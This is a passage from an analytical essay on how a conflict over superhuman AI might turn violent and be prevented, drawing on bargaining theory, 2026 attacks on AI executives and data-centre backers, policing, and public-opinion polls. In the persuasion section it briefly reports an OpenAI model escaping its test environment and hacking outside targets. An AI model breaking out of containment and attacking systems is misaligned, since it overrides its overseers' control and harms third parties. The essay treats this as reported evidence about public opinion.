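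This bears on de Garis's "creeping Cosmism". If machines improve smoothly, opponents may keep giving way because no single step is worth a war. But if opponents expect a particular step to end their power to resist, they have a reason to fight just before it. The Terrans do this in de Garis's 2008 version of the war.

The same arithmetic applies to two governments, but the governments disagree about how large the shift would be, as do experts. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superhuman AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and could defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect those deterrents even against superhuman AI. Whether governments would attack over AI depends partly on who is right. The LessWrong post *Will competition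 over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasons to the AI race and concludes that commitment problems are the more serious danger.

Katzke and Futerman think governments should all prefer that nobody builds superhuman AI, because it might escape its makers' control or destroy their political system. Each government should race only if it believes another is racing. Fearon thought two or three states should be able to solve such a problem by negotiating. If the United States and China can't, then either they don't both see the danger this way, or neither can tell whether the other has stopped racing.

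A dispute over artilects is also harder to settle with promises than the disputes behind ordinary preventive wars. The government of a rising country can at least try to make credible promises about how it will behave. An artilect that nobody controls wouldn't be a party to any deal, so the Cosmists might sincerely promise the Terrans a share of the future and be unable to deliver it.

### Is "build or don't build" indivisible?

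People could bargain over when to build superhuman AI, how capable to let it become, how safe it must be first, and who gets the benefits. Fearon's example of an indivisible prize is the Spanish throne, which helped start the Franco-Prussian War. In principle, the rival princes could have taken turns, but nobody proposed it because it would have been politically absurd. Similarly, AI looks like a yes-or-no question largely because of how people argue about it.

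Timing is the most promising term to negotiate. Committed Cosmists seem unlikely to accept a delay, but by their own reasoning they should mind it less than anyone. Someone who judges everything on a scale of billions of years shouldn't care much about a fifty-year delay, provided it does end. A person with a fatal disease that AI might cure has far more to lose from waiting.

A delay gives opponents what they want first, and builders have to trust that someone will eventually lift the ban. Opponents have to trust that nobody will lift it too early, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. If building superhuman AI can't be undone, the two sides can't settle the dispute by taking turns.

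If the two sides agreed on a capability limit, the most useful machines would be just under it, and a small improvement would put them over. They might also agree on an acceptable risk, say a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and then disagree about whether a particular system meets it. That would still be progress, since they would be arguing about evidence. But the company that built the system would know the most about it and have a motive to make it look safe.

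Sharing the benefits of AI addresses only some fears. Rival governments might settle for access to the technology. Guaranteed access to AI medicines or a share of the profits might win over people who worry about losing their jobs, but wouldn't reassure people who expect AI to kill everyone.

So the question can be divided, but nearly every way of dividing it relies on a promise about the future. Keeping such promises could also be expensive. Powell points out that a side may attack because keeping the peace costs too much, even if it could deter its enemy forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship, and that the United States might have to consider starting the war itself at the best moment. A permanent ban on superhuman AI could create a similar temptation, because governments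 will have to watch more people every year if the computing power needed to build it keeps falling.

### Values people refuse to trade

The theory so far assumes that anyone will compromise if offered enough in return, but some people are insulted by such an offer. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this by surveying people with a stake in a violent dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

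The researchers first separated people who held a position as a sacred value from those who only felt strongly about it. They counted a value as sacred if a person would never trade it for peace, however great the benefit to their own people. By this test, 46 percent of the settlers held a sacred value about the land, as did 54 percent of the students about Jerusalem and the Palestinian right of return, and around 80 percent of the refugees about the right of return.

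They then randomly gave each person one of three hypothetical peace deals. The basic deal required a painful compromise. In one experiment, settlers considered giving up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for peace, with Israel taking in no refugees. The second deal added a material benefit, in this case a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third added a symbolic concession, in which the Palestinians gave up any claim to the right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession changed little in practice, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

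People without a sacred value opposed the deal less when it came with money or another material benefit, as Fearon's theory would predict. The same offer made people with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on this second group. The concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would be intensely angry, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of strong support for violence by three quarters. They didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence can't explain the change.

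The participants were responding to hypothetical deals in a survey, and saying one supports violence is very different from committing it. The effect on settlers' average support for violence was also statistically weak. But the experiments do undermine one of Fearon's answers to indivisibility, that the two sides can usually pay each other, because the payment itself may provoke the people most likely to fight.

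The value doesn't have to be religious either. Atran reports the same backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability, in an extract on The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). If people can come to see nuclear capability as sacred, they could probably see AI that way too. Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict for *Reframing Sacred Values*, which argues that reframing a dispute can help to get past such values.

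Nobody knows whether these results carry over to AI. If they do, a company that offers the public a share of its profits may win over most of its critics while enraging the few who think it has no right to risk their children's lives. Those few might respond better if the company publicly admitted that it had put people at risk without their consent. Opponents could admit in turn that people whom AI could have cured may die because of a delay. Both admissions would be painful, and neither would change the terms of a deal.

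### Movements that nobody can speak for

Fearon's theory treats each state as a single decision-maker that can estimate its odds, strike a deal and make its soldiers honour it. The opponents of AI have no leadership that can do this. If PauseAI signed a compromise, StopAI or a lone gunman could ignore it. The builders aren't much better organised, because researchers can leave a company that accepts a limit and start one that doesn't.

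Small groups also have different reasons for violence. Fearon's puzzle arises only if nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake. But a man who burns down a laboratory may want revenge, fame or the admiration of a few friends, even if the fire discredits his cause. He doesn't need a realistic chance of winning a war.

War can also happen when leaders' interests differ from their country's. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power goes to war because a victory would help it stay there, even though the country as a whole would be better off with a deal. The rulers would rather have most of a smaller pie than risk losing office. A president who has promised to win the AI race might reject a good agreement for the same reason.

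In one respect, though, factions are easier to reconcile than states, because they live under courts that can enforce a deal. A company can break a promise to stop at some limit more easily than it can break a law, provided the police and judges do their jobs. Legal enforcement helps only while both camps trust the state to be neutral. In de Garis's 2008 version, the Cosmists have nobody to enforce anything on their behalf after the coup.

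### A checklist of causes

Any measure to prevent an artilect war should remove at least one of these causes without making another worse:

1. One side misjudges its chances or the other's willingness to fight. A remedy must provide evidence that a bluffer couldn't fake.
2. One side expects to lose its power to resist. A remedy must slow the shift or guarantee that side something it values afterwards.
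3. Striking first brings a large advantage. A remedy must make a surprise attack less useful.
4. Nobody can enforce a deal. A remedy must make breaking it cost more than keeping it.
5. Both sides see only two outcomes. A remedy must give them more terms to bargain over.
6. One side holds its position sacred. A remedy must recognise that value without trying to buy it.
7. Keeping the peace costs too much. A remedy must be affordable for as long as it has to last.
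8. The people who can start the violence gain from it, or answer to nobody. A remedy must change their incentives or take away their means.

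## Keeping opposition to AI from turning violent

Nearly all opposition to AI is peaceful. But in April 2026, two attacks in the United States looked like the start of what de Garis had forecast, though neither killed anyone. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts both as terrorism. The study defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and hope to achieve a political aim by intimidating a wider public, according to an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

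### The attacks so far

On 6 April, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved the rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly backed the project, while residents objected to its pollution and its use of water and power. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, but as of late October there was no known arrest, according to Exame.

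On 10 April, a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then the company's headquarters. No one was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document he had written about "our impending extinction", with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example.

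Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property and with possessing an unregistered weapon, which carry up to 20 and 10 years in prison respectively. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and he could get a life sentence. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven. In April his lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). By July she was saying that he had been acutely psychotic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge then set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Prosecutors have been more cautious than McCabe about using the word "terrorism". The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple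 Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says the department will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

Two days after that attack, police arrested two people over gunfire outside Altman's home. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the house was the intended target. Police later released them, and Metro Weekly (2026) reported that prosecutors had not charged them. Because the motive is unknown, the incident shouldn't count as an attack on AI.

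In September, about ten people vandalised the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute, and of a nearby AI company. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, reports that one slogan called for burning data centres. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her. The headline is stronger than the police account, which mentions broken windows and graffiti. Mila was an odd target because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists calling for caution about superhuman AI.

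By early September, vandals had also destroyed more than 240 cameras made by Flock Safety, an American company. The cameras use AI to read number plates. But someone who smashes one may object only to police surveillance and have no view on superhuman AI.

De Garis predicted sabotage, arson and the assassination of chief executives. Moreno-Gama's alleged target fits that prediction, and his alleged reasoning resembles the Terrans' self-defence argument. The other incidents fit less well. The Indianapolis note was an objection to a building. De Garis also expected organised groups, but McCabe found no organisation behind the April attacks and no link between the attackers. That finding is provisional because police haven't identified the Indianapolis attacker. The Montreal vandals did act as a group, but they only damaged property.

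Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, thinks the violence is accelerating. One of her examples is a foiled plot against an event at the White House, which is linked to AI through a suspect's contact with a group whose complaints included data centres using up water. That link is weak, and two attacks are too few to show a trend.

A bigger danger might be that existing extremists take up the cause. In Michigan and Texas, white supremacists have put up banners and stickers that combine opposition to data centres with antisemitism. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, had warned of something like this in The National (2025), saying such groups could easily draw in parts of both the far left and the far right. Groups that are already organised and used to violence can become dangerous much faster than a new movement.

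### Why people attack

In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, describes three kinds of grievance that AI creates:

- **Economic:** AI takes jobs, makes a few people very rich, and burdens towns with data centres that they never agreed to host.
- **State and institutional power:** governments use AI to watch and kill people, and seem unable to control the companies or protect civilisation from what they build.
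- **Social and personal:** AI weakens communities and people's sense of who they are, or directly injures someone or a person close to them.

Veilleux-Lepage argues that an "accountability gap" makes all three more dangerous. Suppose an algorithm denies someone's claim for benefits. Its designers made their choices months earlier and have never heard of the claimant, and no official decided to refuse the money, so the claimant has nobody in particular to blame. He expects people in this position to direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as a chief executive, a researcher or the councillor who approved a data centre.

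The gap doesn't explain the April attacks very well. Altman openly says what his company is trying to build, and Gibson publicly supported the data centre, so neither attacker had to search for someone to hold responsible. The gap may better explain future attacks by people who have lost a job or a benefit. Veilleux-Lepage says his theory is based on historical comparisons, and that he hasn't tested it or tried to predict how much violence there will be.

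Almost everyone with a grievance stays peaceful, so grievances alone can't explain violence. In a 2015 study, the psychologists Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with 119 who belonged to groups. About 32 percent of those who acted alone had a history of mental illness, compared with 3 percent of the group members. A person can be mentally ill and also have a political motive, so the defence and the prosecution in San Francisco could both be right about Moreno-Gama's state of mind.

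McCabe puts more weight on the belief that peaceful methods have failed. In South Africa, police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress. The next year, members who had given up on peaceful politics formed an armed wing. Opponents of AI in democracies are in a much better position, since they can vote, sue and protest. But someone who expects superhuman AI within three years may feel, like de Garis's Terrans, that these methods are too slow.

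Even if one accepts that reasoning, attacking individuals wouldn't stop AI. A company can replace a dead chief executive within days, and its rivals would carry on. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, attacked scientists and executives for 17 years and killed three people, but computers still improved enormously in that time.

### How animal rights violence grew and subsided

British animal rights activism produced a violent fringe that lasted for decades and then mostly disappeared. The Animal Liberation Front, which started in 1976, told supporters to free animals and damage property without hurting anyone. But it had no membership, so it couldn't expel anybody. Anyone who followed its guidelines could act in its name, and people who wanted to go further used another name. Activists calling themselves the Animal Rights Militia attacked politicians in 1982. In 1990, an attack on a scientist at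 Bristol University injured a passing baby in a pushchair.

Disappointment with politics made things worse. Before the 1997 election, the Labour Party promised to support a royal commission on animal experiments, but it didn't set one up after winning. Barry Horne, who was in prison for arson, went on hunger strike in 1998 to demand an inquiry, and the Animal Rights Militia threatened to kill ten people if he died. He died in 2001 after another hunger strike, and nobody carried out the threat.

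Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals. Activists harassed the company's staff, suppliers and lenders, and in 2001 attackers injured its managing director outside his home.

Some of this worked. The company's bank dropped it, and in 2004 Cambridge University abandoned plans for a primate laboratory, partly because of the cost of security. So violence can achieve something. But the activists didn't get what they most wanted, and the number of animal experiments in Britain rose through the 2000s.

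Attacks fell sharply in the mid-2000s. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to intimidate people connected with animal research. Police built cases against SHAC's organisers, and in 2009 a court jailed seven of them for four to eleven years. Scientists also began to defend their work in public, and hundreds of people marched in Oxford in 2006 to support a new animal laboratory.

It's hard to say how much each of these contributed. The government had ended cosmetics testing on animals in 1998 and Parliament had banned fur farming in 2000, both before SHAC's worst years, so concessions weren't enough by themselves. Convicting the organisers probably mattered a lot. The police did this without banning the cause, and peaceful campaigners carried on throughout.

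### Policing intent or watching activists

Police can look for people who intend violence, or they can monitor everyone who opposes AI. Monitoring everyone produces huge numbers of false alarms. Suppose a million people post angrily about AI and ten of them intend to attack someone. Software that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only one in a hundred of the others, would leave investigators to find those nine among about 10,000 harmless people.

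Friends and relatives can often warn of an attack. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that in about 64 percent of cases the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to do something violent. Police therefore depend on friends and relatives being willing to call them. An activist who thinks the police treat the whole movement as suspects will be much less willing to report a friend.

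Abrams cites reports that American police are already monitoring local opponents of data centres as a possible threat to national security. Companies may be doing something similar. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, published on the news site Cybernews, that Anthropic was building such a system and listed activism as a "global threat". The list Moreno-Gama allegedly carried gives AI companies good reason to look for threats. Ordinary security work includes reading public posts for threats, but not keeping files on people because they went to a protest. Lubrano told AlterNet that the authorities could still avoid the mistakes they had made with other kinds of extremism, but that they were "not off to a great start".

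British police made some of those mistakes with animal rights activists. A secret London police unit sent officers to live among activists for years. One officer who infiltrated the Animal Liberation Front fathered a child with a woman who didn't know he was a policeman. The unit also spied on many peaceful groups. In 2023 a public inquiry concluded that the unit's methods had not been justified in its first fourteen years.

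There is also some evidence that harsher measures can backfire. The criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British attempts to suppress violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, clearly reduced the risk of further attacks, and overall they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence. This is only indirect evidence about opposition to AI, because interning suspects during an armed conflict is very different from monitoring campaigners.

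The best policy for now is for police to act on threats, lists of targets and preparations for an attack, but not on opinions. If a country ever bans superhuman AI, its police should apply the same standard to people who want to build it, and not treat them as suspects just for wanting the ban lifted.

Guards are necessary too, but they tend to shift the danger to people without them. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Veilleux-Lepage's warning that once executives are hard to reach, attackers may turn to researchers or local politicians. A company that protects only its leaders may increase the risk to its junior staff. Gibson had much less protection than the head of a large company would.

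### Answering grievances without rewarding attacks

Governments can also reduce the number of people who feel they have no peaceful option. Dugan and the political scientist Erica Chenoweth tested this approach in a 2012 study of Israeli policy towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Terrorist attacks generally fell after conciliatory measures, and either rose or stayed the same after repressive ones. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since governments may make concessions when they expect calm. The conflict over AI is also far less violent than the one studied.

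A grievance channel is useful to opponents of AI only if it can change the outcome. A public hearing held after the council has signed the contract will probably make people angrier, and so will arresting people who speak out. Wilkins reports that police have arrested scores of Americans who protested at local meetings or defied the officials running them. Abrams recommends that governments take complaints about AI seriously and keep their monitoring narrowly focused on violent intent. She mentions the data-centre moratoriums that 14 states were considering in June 2026 as one way to ease tensions.

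Responding to public anger risks rewarding violence. If Indianapolis had cancelled Gibson's data centre a week after the shooting, people would have learned that shooting at councillors works. But if it had refused ever to reconsider the project, hundreds of peaceful residents would have lost their say because of one criminal. Officials can avoid both problems by keeping to the procedure and timetable already in place, so that the attack neither helps nor hurts the opponents' cause.

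Employees also need a safe way to report concerns. Veilleux-Lepage thinks some future attackers may come from inside the industry, either workers who have lost out to automation or researchers who feel guilty about what they helped build. A researcher who can safely take a warning to a regulator has less reason to sabotage the system. Such warnings would also reveal information that the public and other governments need.

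None of this will satisfy everyone. A person who believes that nobody has the right to risk human extinction won't accept a fair vote to take that risk. But that person will find it harder to recruit others if most opponents think they can still win peacefully.

### Non-violence rules inside protest groups

Protest groups can often tell that a member may turn violent before the police can. In November 2025, StopAI, the Californian group that wants a permanent ban, said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The group cut ties with him and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. A movement that completely distrusted the police would have found it much harder to warn them.

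Training in non-violence also helps. In 1977 the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, required everyone to complete such training before occupying the site. Police arrested 1,414 people, and the occupation stayed peaceful. AI groups could require the same training and state in advance who will speak to the police if a member makes a threat.

A group's rules are limited because they bind only its members, and Moreno-Gama allegedly acted alone. Expelling a member can also cut him off from the people most likely to talk him out of an attack, so the group should try to keep someone he trusts in touch with him.

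Activists also have a selfish reason to stay peaceful. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), and found that 53 percent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Peaceful campaigns attract more people because joining them is less dangerous. But these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, which is quite different from regulating an industry. Chenoweth later reported that the success rate of non-violent campaigns had fallen to about a third in the 2010s, though violent ones did far worse.

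Evidence from democracies is more mixed. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in a 2020 paper that peaceful Black-led protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote among white Americans nearby. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot.

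A violent fringe can even make moderates look better. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) had people read about fictional animal rights and climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property. The groups weren't real and the researchers measured opinions right after the reading, so the experiments are weak evidence about what happens after a real killing. Still, they suggest that moderate groups benefit from being clearly different from violent ones, which they can achieve by condemning attacks at once and without excuses.

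### How both sides talk about doom and inevitability

After the April attacks, Altman published a blog post asking people to tone down anti-AI rhetoric, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Opponents could fairly answer that AI executives helped spread fear of AI; Altman, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

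Some evidence suggests that frightening talk can encourage violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a strong association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, though this doesn't show that the fear came first. In a 2014 experiment, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mild metaphors such as "fighting" for a policy increased support for political violence, but only among people who already had aggressive personalities. That is still worrying, because a speech that leaves nearly everyone unmoved could affect the few people most likely to act violently.

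Asking people who sincerely expect extinction to pretend otherwise would be wrong, and they would lose credibility if they did. They can describe the danger without calling named individuals murderers, and they can explain why attacks would make a halt less likely. AI builders have the same responsibility. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder could also inspire violence, against regulators or protesters.

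Builders should also be careful about saying that superhuman AI is inevitable. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports researchers' warnings that such claims can make people desperate. This is expert opinion that nobody seems to have tested, but the reasoning is plausible, because voting and protesting are pointless if nothing can stop AI. A company could instead say what evidence would make it stop, which would give its critics something to argue about and help hold the company to its word.

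Both sides may also overestimate how violent the other is. In four studies with a total of 4,741 participants, Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink, James Druckman and Willer (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence by 245 to 442 percent. In one experiment, telling participants the true figures cut their own support for violence by 34 percent. In another, it cut their stated willingness to commit violence by 44 percent, and their support for violence was still lower about a month later.

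Larger tests have been less encouraging. In a study of 32,059 Americans, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tried 25 ways of improving partisan attitudes, and the best reduced support for partisan violence by only about three points on a 100-point scale. Sean Westwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive participants made such support look far more common than it was. A correction that changes survey answers also may not reach the rare person who is planning an attack.

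Nobody has run these trials on builders and opponents of AI, though they would be cheap. A neutral group could ask AI researchers how many protesters support violence, ask protesters how many researchers would accept human extinction, and publish the guesses beside each group's real answers. Publishing would backfire if the guesses were too low, so the organisers should run a small survey before publicising anything.

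### Signs that prevention is failing

Exame gives several of McCabe's warning signs, including coordination, copying, open support for violence and a loss of faith in peaceful politics. The history of other movements suggests more. The most important ones to watch for are:

- An attacker cites an earlier attacker as a model or chooses a target from an earlier attacker's list. One such case would matter more than several unrelated acts of vandalism.
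- Organisers raise money, share targets or recruit for attacks. At that point, police are dealing with a group that can survive an arrest.
- Established protest groups stop condemning attacks, or members start to protect people who make threats.
- Peaceful opponents tell each other that courts and elections can no longer stop superhuman AI. This is especially dangerous if they also agree on a date after which it will be too late.
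- Attackers move from prominent executives to ordinary researchers, local officials or their families.
- Police or companies punish people for belonging to a lawful group, and activists stop reporting threats.
- Builders or their supporters start attacking opponents. De Garis's war needs two armed sides, and so far only one has produced any violence.
- A politician excuses an attack, or uses one to outlaw peaceful opposition.

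## Persuading the public

Persuasion could prevent an artilect war in two ways. One side could win over so many people that the other gave up, or most people could accept a compromise and isolate the extremists on both sides. De Garis expected neither to happen in time, because both camps would already be arming by the time most people were frightened enough to side with the Terrans.

De Garis's lecture audiences split roughly evenly when they voted on whether to build artilects, and he thought such a division would make the war more bitter. But he accepted only a yes or a no, so nobody could vote to wait or to build something less powerful. The vote also didn't distinguish people who lean slightly towards artilects from those who would die for them.

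### How the wording changes the answer

When pollsters offer a middle option, most Americans take it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. Between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. Between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent chose the ban. Campaigners on either side of a ban could honestly quote this survey to show that most voters agree with them. The proposed ban would last only until research proved the systems safe, so even the 21 percent who preferred it to standards weren't necessarily Terrans.

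In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That is close to the ban most of these voters turned down. But this time they were offered no alternative, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys.

In September 2026 Politico commissioned a poll on whether to pause AI development or continue it. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent of 2,064 American adults wanted a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue, and the rest didn't know. The pollsters also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support for a pause was between 45 and 51 percent in all six countries.

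Other polls from the same month gave mixed results. In a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress, more than two-thirds of US voters backed a bill to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Yet very few of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to stop AI completely. They wanted to slow it down, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. It would be hard to do both unless China slows down too.

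Sponsors choose a poll's questions, so it helps to know what they want. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants superintelligence prohibited, published a poll in which just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. That condition probably matters as much as the sponsor, because people can favour such a pause whether they expect the proof to take six months or think it's impossible.

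About 30 percent of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. This is probably the best estimate so far of how many people are Terrans, although people who say this in a survey would not necessarily fight for it.

Answers about extinction vary just as much. In Politico's poll, 63 percent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant or moderate risk of doing so. A few weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

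Americans also seem to like the idea of international agreements. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent supported coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 percent opposed it. The University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities of both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. But supporting coordination with allies is much easier than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

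These polls suggest that neither a permanent ban nor unrestricted development is likely to win a clear majority. A compromise has much better prospects, provided people still accept it once somebody has to decide what counts as safe.

### Which messages change people's minds

Campaigners who want limits on AI may do better by talking about jobs and children than about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The paper suggests that extinction is less persuasive because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to imagine a danger that nobody has experienced.

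But preferring one message to another doesn't show that either changed anyone's mind. And a campaign about jobs might win support for retraining schemes but do nothing to limit superhuman AI.

A real event can make extreme dangers easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the researchers quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the researchers instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. The story persuaded both groups, although the researchers had also changed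 other parts of the script, which may explain some of the effect. Conservatives were also more willing to accept specific rules, such as a way to switch AI off in a crisis, than "more regulation".

A long discussion can change people's views a lot, at least for a while. In March 2026, people attended a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide halt. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 of them gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unrestricted AI development would lead to extinction or something nearly as bad rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who knew least about the subject changed their views the most. But all 89 had chosen to attend, as de Garis's audiences had.

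Good news about AI also changes opinions. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages raised people's estimates of the danger the most, while hopeful ones produced the most support for regulation, partly by convincing people that regulation could work.

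Most of these effects may be short-lived. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people argue for British policies in text conversations with paid participants. The human persuaders moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, only 0.4 points of that remained, too little to distinguish from zero. The policies were not specifically about AI, but there is no obvious reason why the effects of arguments about AI would last longer. A movement that persuades people this year may therefore have to do so again before the next vote.

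### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The American campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s had a simple demand and wide public support, both of which opponents of AI would like to have. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and voters in eight states approved a freeze that November. Polls put support at around 70 percent, though it fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviets might cheat. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn, and neither country froze its arsenal.

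On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million of the country's 234 million people watched it, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023).

Researchers phoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. *Before and after the day after* reports that the film didn't transform views about nuclear war or defence, or start a wave of activism. It even helped President Reagan, because the public rallied round its leader. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the film and again after it, and thought that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression. Trippenbach and colleagues cite their work as evidence that films can make an issue seem more important. Both studies could be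 right, because people can worry more about nuclear war without changing their minds about what the government should do.

The film may have had more effect on Reagan himself. He watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." In January 1984 he gave a much friendlier speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The television producer David Craig, quoted in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), wrote a book arguing that the film helped end the Cold War.

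That is hard to prove. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) points out that Reagan's government had already faced a series of crises that autumn and still deployed new missiles in Europe after the broadcast. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, probably mattered far more to the 1987 treaty than any film. The campaign probably made Reagan more eager to be seen negotiating, but a deal took years and needed a willing Soviet partner.

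A film about AI might have less effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that viewers in 1983 could draw on pictures of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War, while nobody has comparable memories of an AI disaster. An audience that size would also be hard to assemble today because, as ABC 17 News notes, the big networks have lost their dominance and people no longer watch the same programmes at the same time.

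### Low priority, party loyalty and money

Most people worry about AI, but they worry more about other things. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 percent of American voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh out of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent. Data centres provoke stronger feelings, and 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby. But someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on superhuman AI, and might drop the objection if the company paid for a new power station.

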